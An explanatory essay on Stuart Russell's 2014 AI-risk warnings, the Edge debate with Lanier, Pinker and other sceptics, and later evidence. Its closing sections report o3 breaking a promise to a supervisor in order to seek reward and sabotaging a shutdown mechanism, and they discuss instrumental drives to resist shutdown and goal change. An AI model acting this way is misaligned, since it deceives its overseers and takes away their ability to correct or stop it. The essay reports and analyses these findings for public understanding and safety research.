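# Stuart Russell's first public warnings about AI risk: the 2014 op-ed with Stephen Hawking and "Of Myths and Moonshine"

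## How the 2014 op-ed came about and what it argued

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook on AI. In 2014 he published two short texts warning that success in his own field could endanger humanity. He wrote the first, an op-ed, with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and it appeared in the Huffington Post on 19 April and in The Independent on 1 May. The second, "Of Myths and Moonshine", was a comment of about 500 words on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate. Russell posted it in November, after the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had called the danger of AI a myth. Both texts concern superintelligence, meaning a machine that makes much better decisions than humans in nearly all fields.

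### From a textbook question to a film

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces his concern about AI to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*. An aspiring literary theorist in the novel asks a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them, which confuses them. Russell, who had recently moved to Berkeley, thought someone should ask the leaders of AI a similar question. They wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as people but had given almost no thought to what would happen if they succeeded. He and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but most of them were outside the field. By 2013 Russell had decided that the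 question belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

Russell took his concerns to his colleagues first. In August 2013 he chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" in Beijing at IJCAI, a leading international AI conference. The other speakers were Henry Kautz, a former president of the main American AI association; Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car; and the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, whose blog post is the best record of the event. As Bryson (2013) recalls in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, the panellists argued over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. When one optimist objected that catastrophes destroy only some group of people, never everyone, Bryson answered that groups are getting bigger. Thrun was extremely optimistic. Russell, she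 recalls, wanted AI researchers to think hard and organise themselves as scientists had over biological weapons in the Nixon years, and to do better than the physicists had done. The speakers half expected an empty room, because it was a Friday afternoon and the contributed talks were over, but the hall was full. The turnout shows that specialists were interested in the subject before the press was, though not that they agreed with Russell.

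Russell tried the idea on the public three months later, in a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London to an audience of mostly retired people without scientific training. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

1. Everyone dies, from an asteroid, a climate catastrophe or a pandemic.
2. Everyone lives forever, because medicine defeats ageing.
3. People invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe.
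4. A superior alien civilisation visits.
5. People invent superintelligent AI.

He picked the fifth, superintelligent AI, because it would help people avoid the physical catastrophes and would deliver eternal life and faster-than-light travel if either is possible. He then compared it with the fourth, the arrival of aliens. If aliens gave notice that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years, he said, there would be pandemonium, but the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming". He told the audience that success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last".

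The film *Transcendence* gave Russell a chance to say this to many more people. In April 2014, National Public Radio called him at a conference in Iceland to ask for an interview about it. He had not seen it, so when he stopped in Boston for a Defense Department meeting, he took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing it. In the film, anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp, whose mind then runs on a quantum supercomputer and threatens to take over the world. Russell describes the op-ed that followed as a review of *Transcendence*, but it uses the film mainly to introduce its subject.

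### The argument

In *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek argue against complacency. They begin by warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever. As evidence of recent progress, they first cite self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They see these as symptoms of an arms race in information technology, fueled by unprecedented investment, and expect later achievements to far surpass them. That expectation has held up well. In 2014, though, the list showed that the field had momentum but gave little indication of where it was going, because every item was a narrow tool.

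Russell and his co-authors then argue that because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, tools that magnify intelligence might help people eradicate war, disease and poverty. They conclude that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that it might also be the last unless people learn to avoid the risks. These potential benefits would make giving up the research very unattractive, although the op-ed does not draw out this point.

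They group the risks by how soon they might arise. In the near term, armed forces were considering autonomous weapons that select and kill targets without a human decision, and the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation, a point they take from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In the long term, machines might outwit financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand.

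Probably the most important sentence in the op-ed separates the last of these dangers from the others. It says that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. An autonomous weapon is dangerous because of the general or dictator who deploys it, so familiar remedies such as treaties, laws and courts apply. Something similar is true of an economy in which the owners of the machines take most of the gains. But nobody would control a machine that could out-manipulate every leader, so giving it to a better owner would not help. The op-ed does not explain why such a machine would do something its makers did not want. Russell addressed that question in November, with an argument about machines that pursue badly specified objectives.

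The op-ed argues from physics that machines could surpass human brains. A brain is an arrangement of particles, and no physical law prevents other arrangements from performing more advanced computations. This is a good answer to anyone who holds that machines could never surpass brains, even in principle, but it doesn't establish when that might happen or how likely it is.

Tegmark had addressed this difficulty more directly in an earlier essay for Edge, *Life As We Know It*. He granted that many experts doubted superhuman machines would come soon, and that people were nowhere near consensus. But he thought that if there was even a 1% chance of such a transition within our lifetime, a reasonable precaution would be to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying it and deciding what to do. The numbers are debatable, but the op-ed is weaker without this kind of reasoning, which explains why something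 that is only possible can be worth preparing for.

The op-ed then turns to how quickly machines might improve, citing the mathematician Irving Good, who in 1965 described what people now call an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is itself intellectual work. If a machine did that work better than people do, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and machines might soon far surpass human ability. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called the result "the Singularity" in 1993 and argued that nobody could make reliable predictions beyond it. This process leads to an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly from one round to the next. If each round gained only half as much as the one before, all the rounds together would never gain more than twice what the first did. The op-ed says only that an explosive transition "is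 possible", and the argument supports no more than that. The possibility matters because a fast transition would leave little time to correct mistakes, so preparation would have to come first.

Finally, they ask whether anyone is preparing, and return to Russell's comparison with aliens. If a superior civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly tell it to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on. Yet this, they write, is more or less what is happening with AI. The comparison is very effective, but it assumes that superintelligence, like the aliens, will arrive in a few decades. Nothing earlier in the op-ed shows that it will arrive by then, or at all, and a reader who doubts it will find the joke funny and be no more worried than before. In his own version at Dulwich, Russell also said that superintelligent AI is much more likely to arrive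 than aliens are, and that people have some say over it, but the op-ed omits both points.

### Who wrote it

Russell explicitly claims one sentence of the op-ed, the line about the biggest event in human history, which he says came from his Dulwich talk. The alien comparison was in that talk too. Much of the rest reads like Tegmark's writing. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who discussed the op-ed on his blog at the time, guessed that Tegmark had started the project and drafted the text, because it was so similar in content and style to an earlier text of Tegmark's on the same theme.

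*Life As We Know It* supports this guess. In that essay Tegmark had already written that there was "no physical law precluding particles" from being arranged for more advanced computation, and that Irving Good "realized in 1965" what superhuman machines could do. He had also written that whoever controlled the technology would be outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and "out-manipulating all human leaders". All of this recurs in the op-ed almost word for word. Tegmark had also complained that people were "curiously complacent", an idea that reappears in the op-ed's title. The arguments that superhuman machines are possible and that they could lead to an intelligence explosion therefore came from Tegmark's earlier prose, while the most quotable line and the best joke came from Russell. There is no comparable trace of contributions from Hawking and Wilczek, who may have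 edited the op-ed or only signed it.

The Huffington Post's headline named nobody. The Independent's headline began with Hawking's name and quoted a remark about whether we are taking AI seriously enough, which does not appear in the article. The newspaper also ran a photograph of him, so British readers could easily have thought the argument was his alone. The text was nearly the same in both versions. The Independent changed the aliens' "text message" to a "message", cut "small" from "small non-profit institutes", and corrected the name of Cambridge's risk centre. It also addressed the closing appeal to "all of us" instead of to everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals".

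### How people received it

The trade press reported the op-ed as a Hawking story. In *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, Rougeau turned a warning about machines beyond human control into one about a phone assistant. Rougeau also told readers that computers more powerful than the brain were likely in "the coming decades". The four authors had used that phrase about AI's achievements in general. They had said only that physics allows such computers, not how likely they were.

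On 10 May a blogger writing as Singularity Utopia responded to the op-ed by coining the term "Hawking Fallacy" for what the blogger considered an irrational fear of AI. The blogger argued that a superintelligent machine would be rational, and that a rational being would have no interest in wiping out or enslaving humanity. Cameron (2014), in *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*, answered that the four scientists had shown no hatred or fear of AI and were asking for more discussion of its ethics. She noted that The Independent's editors had added the subheading about the last event in history, which seemed to her to have troubled critics most. But she did not entirely agree with the scientists, and thought people would more probably merge with their machines than face them as rivals.

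On internet forums where people had worried about AI for years, readers pointed out that the physicists were writing outside their own subject and that the piece was too short to persuade anyone who was not already concerned, but they were impressed by Russell's signature and thought it a real change. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research institute, had a more direct reason to be pleased, since its notice of the op-ed described Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as its advisors. Three of the four authors therefore advised one of the institutes that they named as exceptions to the general neglect, and Tegmark had just co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. These connections do not make the complaint of neglect false, but readers might have wanted to know about them, and the newspapers' author notes mentioned only professorships, books and prizes.

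The sociologist Vassilis Galanos has since studied such warnings. *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019) gives a chronology of public statements made between 2014 and 2018 about AI as an existential threat, and traces their influence on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos calls the people who made these statements "expanding experts", meaning people with undoubted standing in their own fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommended bringing them into policymaking. For a doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists based in the UK, and again noted that the people who build the technology had seldom shaped the public debate about it.

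This is a fair description of Hawking and Wilczek, but not of Russell, whose textbook had taught many of the specialists in question. Russell's involvement makes the op-ed an awkward case for Galanos's account. But the op-ed is fairly good evidence for a narrower version of the complaint, since The Independent put Hawking in the headline even though it had an AI expert available.

### Was almost nobody preparing?

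The op-ed said that little serious research on these dangers existed outside a few non-profit institutes. This was about right in 2014. Only a handful of the organisations that do technical research on AI safety today existed then. Of the four institutes named in the op-ed, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up its technical programme in the same year and turned to advocacy, which is also the main work of the Future of Life Institute. The Cambridge centre continues as a small research group.

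The field of AI safety has since grown a great deal, mostly after 2020. Organisations concerned with AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from some 400 in 2022. About 600 worked in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The estimate misses many academics and several Chinese groups but includes some people at broad research centres who work on the subject only part-time, so the true number could well be higher. Training fellowships alone expect to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. The complaint that almost nobody works on the problem is therefore out of date. Whether enough people now work on it depends on how likely and how near the danger is, which the op-ed did not estimate.

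Russell returned to the sentence from Dulwich in the preface to *Human Compatible*, where he used it to set out the book's purpose, which is to explain why much greater intelligence could end human history and how people can prevent that. He took up the theme again in a live conversation with Pat Joseph, the editor of Berkeley's alumni magazine. By February 2025, CAA Chicago, a branch of the alumni association, was sharing a recording of it. The magazine's editors titled the podcast version *Will AI Be Humanity's Last Act?* and introduced it with his line, by then more than eleven years old, about the biggest event and perhaps the last.

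## The sceptics' case: Jaron Lanier and the Edge discussion

In November 2014, almost seven months after the op-ed appeared, Lanier visited John Brockman, the editor of Edge. News reports about the dangers of AI were bothering Lanier, especially a CNBC story from June about warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He talked for an hour, and Edge published the talk on 14 November as *The Myth Of AI*. Lanier (2014) says that he respects both men tremendously, but that talk of machines taking over is a silly way to express anxiety about where technology is going. Like the newspapers in the spring, he treats the warnings as the work of famous outsiders and does not mention Russell.

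Brockman invited replies of up to 500 words for Edge's Reality Club, and eighteen people contributed, including Russell. *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, counted Lanier among several prominent doubters, including the philosopher John Searle, who had written on the subject in *The New York Review of Books* in October.

### The myth and its costs

Lanier objects to the story that techniques such as deep learning will lead to a new form of life that will surpass humans and may destroy them. He doesn't object to the techniques themselves. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition software, he loves that kind of work, and he thinks it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning. He says that AI is more dangerous as a fake thing than it would be as a real one, because the story does harm whether or not anyone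 ever builds such a life form.

Lanier argues that some of the harm falls on the field itself. Every few years people promise too much, the machines disappoint, and the field enters what researchers call an AI winter, when funding dries up, startups fail and careers end. He admits that this complaint is not original, and it has held up less well than the rest of his essay. His examples of overpromising were fully self-driving cars and programs that can hold a full conversation. Both now exist, and no AI winter has followed.

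People also defer to programs that they believe are intelligent. Netflix had few films to stream in 2014, and Lanier thought its recommendations distracted customers from how little there was to choose from. Where the choice is larger, nobody knows what they would have picked without the recommendations, so nobody can tell whether the recommendations are good. A system that learns from people's choices also learns from the effects of its own earlier suggestions. To measure taste properly, it would need data from people it had never influenced. Otherwise it only measures which manipulations work. A company can partly correct for this by withholding recommendations from some customers at random, but those customers still live among people who follow the recommendations. Lanier expected reliance on such systems to produce mass incompetence, not a murderous computer like the one in the *Terminator*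 films.

His economic argument, probably the best in the essay, is about translation software. For about three decades researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate between two languages with little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results by matching new text against huge collections of human translations. Because news and slang change daily, the software needs fresh examples every day. It therefore depends on millions of translators who don't know they are contributing and aren't paid for it.

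Lanier rejects the comparison, often made by people who defend new technology, between displaced workers and the buggy whip industry. He argues that translators are the opposite of buggy whips because translation software still needs them. He also disputes the claim that free services repay them. A musician who lives from gig to gig, he points out, earns nothing on the day a child falls ill, and people invented savings, employment and property to protect themselves from that risk. His argument fits today's language models at least as well as it fitted the translation software of 2014, since these models learn from the writing of vast numbers of people, most of whom were not paid for it.

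Lanier thinks talk of superintelligence resembles religion. Technical people reject the old superstitions and then rebuild them, with superintelligence as the god and the singularity as the end of days. Priests once told people that they were serving a deity when they were really serving an elite, and Lanier sees the same deception in the claim that translators are "helping the AI" and not the owners of the biggest computers. This is a fair point about who profits, but a poor argument about whether superintelligent machines are possible or dangerous, since a belief can resemble religion and still be true. His argument about forecasts is better. Even if progress is accelerating, we can't conclude that we will reach the goal soon unless we know how far away it is, and nobody knows how the brain represents most kinds of thought.

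### The killer drones

Lanier addresses the danger with a thought experiment. Suppose someone finds a cheap way to 3-D print a small drone that can fly around and kill a person. In one version, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print so many that nobody can find them all. In the other, a self-directed AI takes over 3-D printers and does the same thing. Lanier argues that the difference doesn't matter because the problem is the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, which here is the drone. With enough drones, even a random process could do the killing. Society therefore has to find some way to stop people from doing harm with such devices. That is a hard political problem, and he thinks people in the technology industry lose themselves in fantasies about AI to avoid facing it.

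Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied on 18 November in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He compared Lanier's conclusion to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Chimpanzees have strong hands too, but they have never built a drone. Intelligence lets its owner make new actuators or obtain someone else's. Lanier's conclusion seems to follow only because he has the teenagers and the AI use the same drones in the same way. That leaves out what a superintelligence might do differently, such as anticipating the police, talking officials out of a search, or moving to another weapon once someone had switched off the printers.

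People disagree about how much an AI could do without a body. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who also contributed to the Edge discussion, later came close to Lanier's position. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that without human cooperation an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to give it processors, power and robots. The writer Émile P. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, thought an AI could use any electronic device within reach as its fingers, from laboratory equipment to satellites. Pinker's argument is a good answer to stories in which a computer takes over moments after someone turns it on. But a machine that could persuade or pay people would have their cooperation, and companies now give AI systems access to email, money and code because the access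 makes the systems more useful.

The teenagers also can't attack more people at a time than they have pilots unless the drones steer themselves, which means the drones already contain AI. Russell explained why this matters in a conversation with Pinker, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). There are a hundred million or more Kalashnikov rifles in private hands, he said, but each needs a person to carry it, and a million soldiers need another ten million people to feed, train, transport and protect them. Autonomous weapons need no such army, so one truckload could kill a million people. AI far short of superintelligence can therefore make a very large difference.

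Lanier had set the AI aside as speculative because no algorithm was yet good enough to run such drones. As Lanier was leaving Brockman, the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff arrived and told them to look out for his article the following week. The article, about bombs that can pick whom to kill, ran on the front page two days before Lanier's essay came out. By 2020 Russell could point to a Turkish company that advertised a small explosive drone as able to track and attack people autonomously.

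Lanier's policy point still holds despite these objections. Controls on killer drones protect people from teenagers, terrorists and machines alike, and can be adopted without first settling whether superintelligence is coming. Russell also wants a world without such weapons. Lanier's only mistake is treating control of the actuators as a substitute for work on the AI.

### Brooks, Pinker, Kelly and Smolin

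The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had published his own reassurance three days before Lanier's. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), on Robohub, he says that the people spreading alarm are "in tech but not AI" and mistake progress in one kind of learning for progress towards a machine with intentions. A program can learn to recognise cats in pictures without knowing that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. Brooks thinks the Roomba may have more volition than any other robot, since it finds its way around moved furniture and circles over a dirty patch until the dirt stops rattling, but it doesn't know that people exist. To be evil, an AI would need intentions, dexterity and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them, and Brooks expects that to take centuries.

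Brooks's remark about outsiders fits Hawking and Musk but not Russell. He also assumes that a dangerous machine must be malevolent. A Roomba does not distinguish people from other obstacles, but this is harmless mainly because a Roomba is weak. In the 2020 conversation, Russell drew the opposite lesson from the algorithms that choose what billions of people see on social media. He said that they do not know people exist either, but still learn to manipulate them. These algorithms are closely related to the recommendation systems that Lanier had complained about.

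In his Edge comment, as Muehlhauser quotes it, Pinker accuses the worriers of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and does not supply the goal. He attributes the occasional human despot to the way natural selection shaped our brains, a history that machines built by engineers don't share. Muehlhauser agreed with the premise, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had called the orthogonality thesis in his book *Superintelligence*, published that year. But the premise helps Pinker less than he supposes, because it also implies that intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it.

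The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that people would have time to correct AI as it developed. *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, his response to Lanier, which he also posted on his blog, The Technium, rather oddly counts Lanier among those raising the alarm. Kelly had asked AI researchers whether AI was improving exponentially. They could show him exponential growth in processors and data, but not in intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. He concluded that people would have decades to adjust. He expected them to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, and as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. Muehlhauser answered with the example of the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. The speed damages Kelly's argument more than the losses do, because his plan depends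 on people having time to intervene.

In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, the physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Muehlhauser thought that all three were attacking arguments that MIRI and Bostrom's institute did not make. He told Smolin that their case does not assume exponential progress, or human-level AI within about twenty years. He told Pinker that they do not expect machines to want people dead, but that taking over the world would help a machine achieve almost any goal. He told Kelly that a machine would have the same kind of reason to improve itself and to stop people from altering it, so such behaviour is not just one scenario among many. Russell made a similar argument when he joined the discussion. Not everyone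 on Edge was a sceptic. Muehlhauser agreed most with Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that the perils of AI are as real as its benefits.

### Pinker and Russell in 2020

By June 2020, when he talked to Russell on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Pinker had extended his case to cover accidental harm as well as the desire to dominate. He said that an intelligent system need not try to preserve itself. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings because its behaviour serves the colony. He said that stories about a machine curing cancer by experimenting on unwilling humans refute themselves, because they need designers brilliant enough to build the machine and foolish enough to give it one goal and control of the planet without testing it. Even a car, he said, has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. He also used a remark of Russell's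 against him, that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is just called building bridges.

Russell replied that the number of goals does not matter. A machine's goals together amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the people who write them will leave things out. Nobody would think to mention the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He also did not trust testing. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic circuitry, and a test of a superintelligent machine would have to cover its effects on the whole world.

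Pinker's best answer was that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a machine might do, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee how people will respond, so the all-conquering superintelligence of the stories is unlikely to exist. This is a good reason to doubt that any machine could plan flawlessly, but a machine would only have to plan better than people to beat them. Russell offered the fossil fuel industry as an example of something that already pursues a bad objective and has outwitted everyone else. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

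Pinker also worried about wasted effort. He said that if any chance of extinction, however tiny, justifies any expense, then people should prepare for toxic killer gerbils, even though climate change, pandemics and nuclear war need their attention. Russell asked whether Pinker would still dismiss the gerbils if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them.

Russell's and Pinker's forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either restrict the technology or make it safe. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Their real disagreement was about whether describing catastrophes is part of making a technology safe. Pinker regarded most of the scenarios as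 exercises of imagination, far from ordinary engineering. Russell compared them to asking what would happen in a nuclear reactor if molten sodium met water. Russell's argument is stronger, because Pinker relies on engineers to prevent disasters, and they can hardly prevent a failure that nobody has described.

### The sceptics in 2026

Lanier has extended the translation argument into a general account of AI. The introduction to *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*, a transcript by Pangambam S (2026) of Lanier's appearance on the podcast StarTalk, summarises his view that AI is a human collaboration and not an independent creature. In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, the columnist Marie Boran (2026) thinks his ideas have become more prescient with age. That is true of his concern for the people who supply the data. But his view does not settle whether AI is dangerous,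 because a system that people built out of human work can still do things that none of them wanted. Lanier now works at Microsoft, under an agreement that lets him criticise the company.

Brooks still pushes back against hype. Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quotes him as saying that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog is much harder to make than most people imagine. Brooks also publicly scores his own forecasts, and his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* has a section on what surprised him and what he had missed eight years earlier.

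Pinker has been the most active of the three. In September 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, he responded instead with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). In it he accepts that the dangers of AI are real but argues that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom on 23 November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Four days later he appeared on the podcast of Michael Shermer, who had also taken part in the Edge discussion. In the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), they discuss whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, a question Pinker had answered on Edge twelve years earlier.

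## Russell's reply: a capable machine with the wrong objective

Russell joined the Edge discussion late, with "Of Myths and Moonshine" appearing after Muehlhauser's post of 18 November. MIRI later noted on that post that Russell's reply echoed some of its points. Russell opens with a story from nuclear physics about how quickly events can prove an expert wrong. He uses it to challenge Brooks, who expected dangerous AI to take centuries, but never mentions Lanier. He also borrows a phrase from another contributor, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold.

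Russell still answers two of Lanier's points. Lanier had attacked the story of a new form of life that surpasses humans, but Russell's argument requires only a machine that is good at making decisions. Lanier had also said the danger lay in the actuators. Russell points out that a machine on the internet would be connected to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure, so it would already have plenty of actuators. He does not address Lanier's points about unpaid translators, untestable recommendations, AI winters or the comparison with religion. Most of these are complaints about how people treat each other in the name of AI, and Lanier could be right about all of them without Russell being wrong.

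Russell agrees with the sceptics that many arguments for worrying about AI are unconvincing, especially those that apply Moore's law bluntly or expect consciousness and evil intent to emerge by themselves. He thinks many contributors were answering these arguments and ignoring better ones by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He says nobody has to prove that AI will end the world, as long as there is a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". This is a low standard that far-fetched threats might also meet, so the essay's value depends on how good its argument is.

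### The argument

Russell's main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number. Since an action can have several possible outcomes, the machine multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, which is better than a certain 4. The best decision is the action with the highest expected utility. The procedure doesn't check whether the numbers are the right ones, and a more capable machine is only better at finding actions with high expected utility.

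Russell then gives two reasons to worry. The utility function may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed in its task.

He supports the first with a claim about optimisation. If a system can adjust n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them. For example, suppose a factory has 100 units of power to divide between output, x, and pollution treatment, y. Its owners tell a machine to maximise x, but people value x times y, because they want both goods and clean air.

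| Output (x), the machine's score | Pollution treatment (y) | Value to people (x × y) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The machine's score rises at every step. People benefit too until the power is evenly divided, and then they lose everything they gained and more. Anyone who watched only the first step would conclude that the machine was working well and should be given more freedom. A weaker machine that got stuck at 50 would have left people better off than one that optimised perfectly.

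The example works only because output and treatment compete for the same power. If the treatment plant had its own power supply, the machine would gain nothing by shutting it down. Russell doesn't state this condition, though he does say "often" rather than "always". The condition would usually hold for a very capable machine, because nearly everything people care about uses land, energy or materials that the machine could put to another use.

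Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), working at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, proved a formal version of the claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, every feature of the world that people care about has a minimum, and limited resources mean that the features can't all be high at once. They show that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective, and get a higher score.

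This need not be a disaster, because some minimums may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the losses have no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature left out of the objective must be able to fall low enough. In the paper's example, a website's owners value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they set the recommendation algorithm to maximise only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below where it started.

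Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The machine could leave every feature missing from its objective as it found it, but then its designers would have to protect many things they had failed to list. In the factory, holding treatment at 80 would also leave the machine with nothing to do. People could instead revise the objective as they go, for instance by stopping the machine at 50. This brings steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The machine must also let people change its objective, and Russell's second point gives us reason to doubt that it would.

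### Why a machine might resist being switched off

The second point comes from Omohundro, whose *Basic AI Drives* argued that advanced AI systems would converge on certain potentially dangerous goals, and from Bostrom, who developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. These are instrumental goals, which a machine pursues because they help it achieve something else. Muehlhauser's post for MIRI gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and people who might interfere would be a threat to the calculation. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since it would probably calculate fewer digits with a different one.

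Russell's argument depends on both points, because the danger comes from a machine that has the wrong objective and is capable enough to defend it. A bad objective does limited harm if people can switch the machine off and correct it, and a machine that protects a good objective may do no harm at all. Pinker's later example of an iPhone that does nothing to save itself from falling into the toilet doesn't answer this argument, because an iPhone can't work out that falling in would stop it from doing its job.

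### Evidence from trained models

In 2014 Russell was reasoning about machines that did not exist. Researchers can now test both points on language models, and the first has held up well, although not quite in the form he gave it.

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may end up doing what its developers intend, or doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. These look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took early and late snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned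 from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either finish the work or keep a promise to a supervisor.

The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's 9% is more revealing than its 87%, because it had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. It mostly kept its promise when it learned that honesty would score well, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task.

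Russell had imagined designers who write down the wrong objective. Here, training produced a model that increasingly followed something other than its developers' wishes. However, the snapshots were not the version of o3 that the public used, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may seek reward in one kind of task but not another.

The evidence on shutdown is more disputed. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave several models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

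Google DeepMind researchers ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a more ordinary explanation. The model had instructions both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, but it was unclear which mattered more. When warned in advance, the model complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took precedence over everything else, it complied in every run, even when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same wording worked on o3. They concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a survival instinct. However, Palisade's own clearer instructions had reduced the resistance without ending it.

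This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the models were afraid to die, but Russell never said that machines would fear death. He said that they would protect themselves "not for their own sake, but to succeed in [their] assigned task", and when Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned the unfinished task. The DeepMind result matters instead because a sentence of plain English removed the behaviour. If that kept working on more capable models, Russell's problem would be much easier than he thought.

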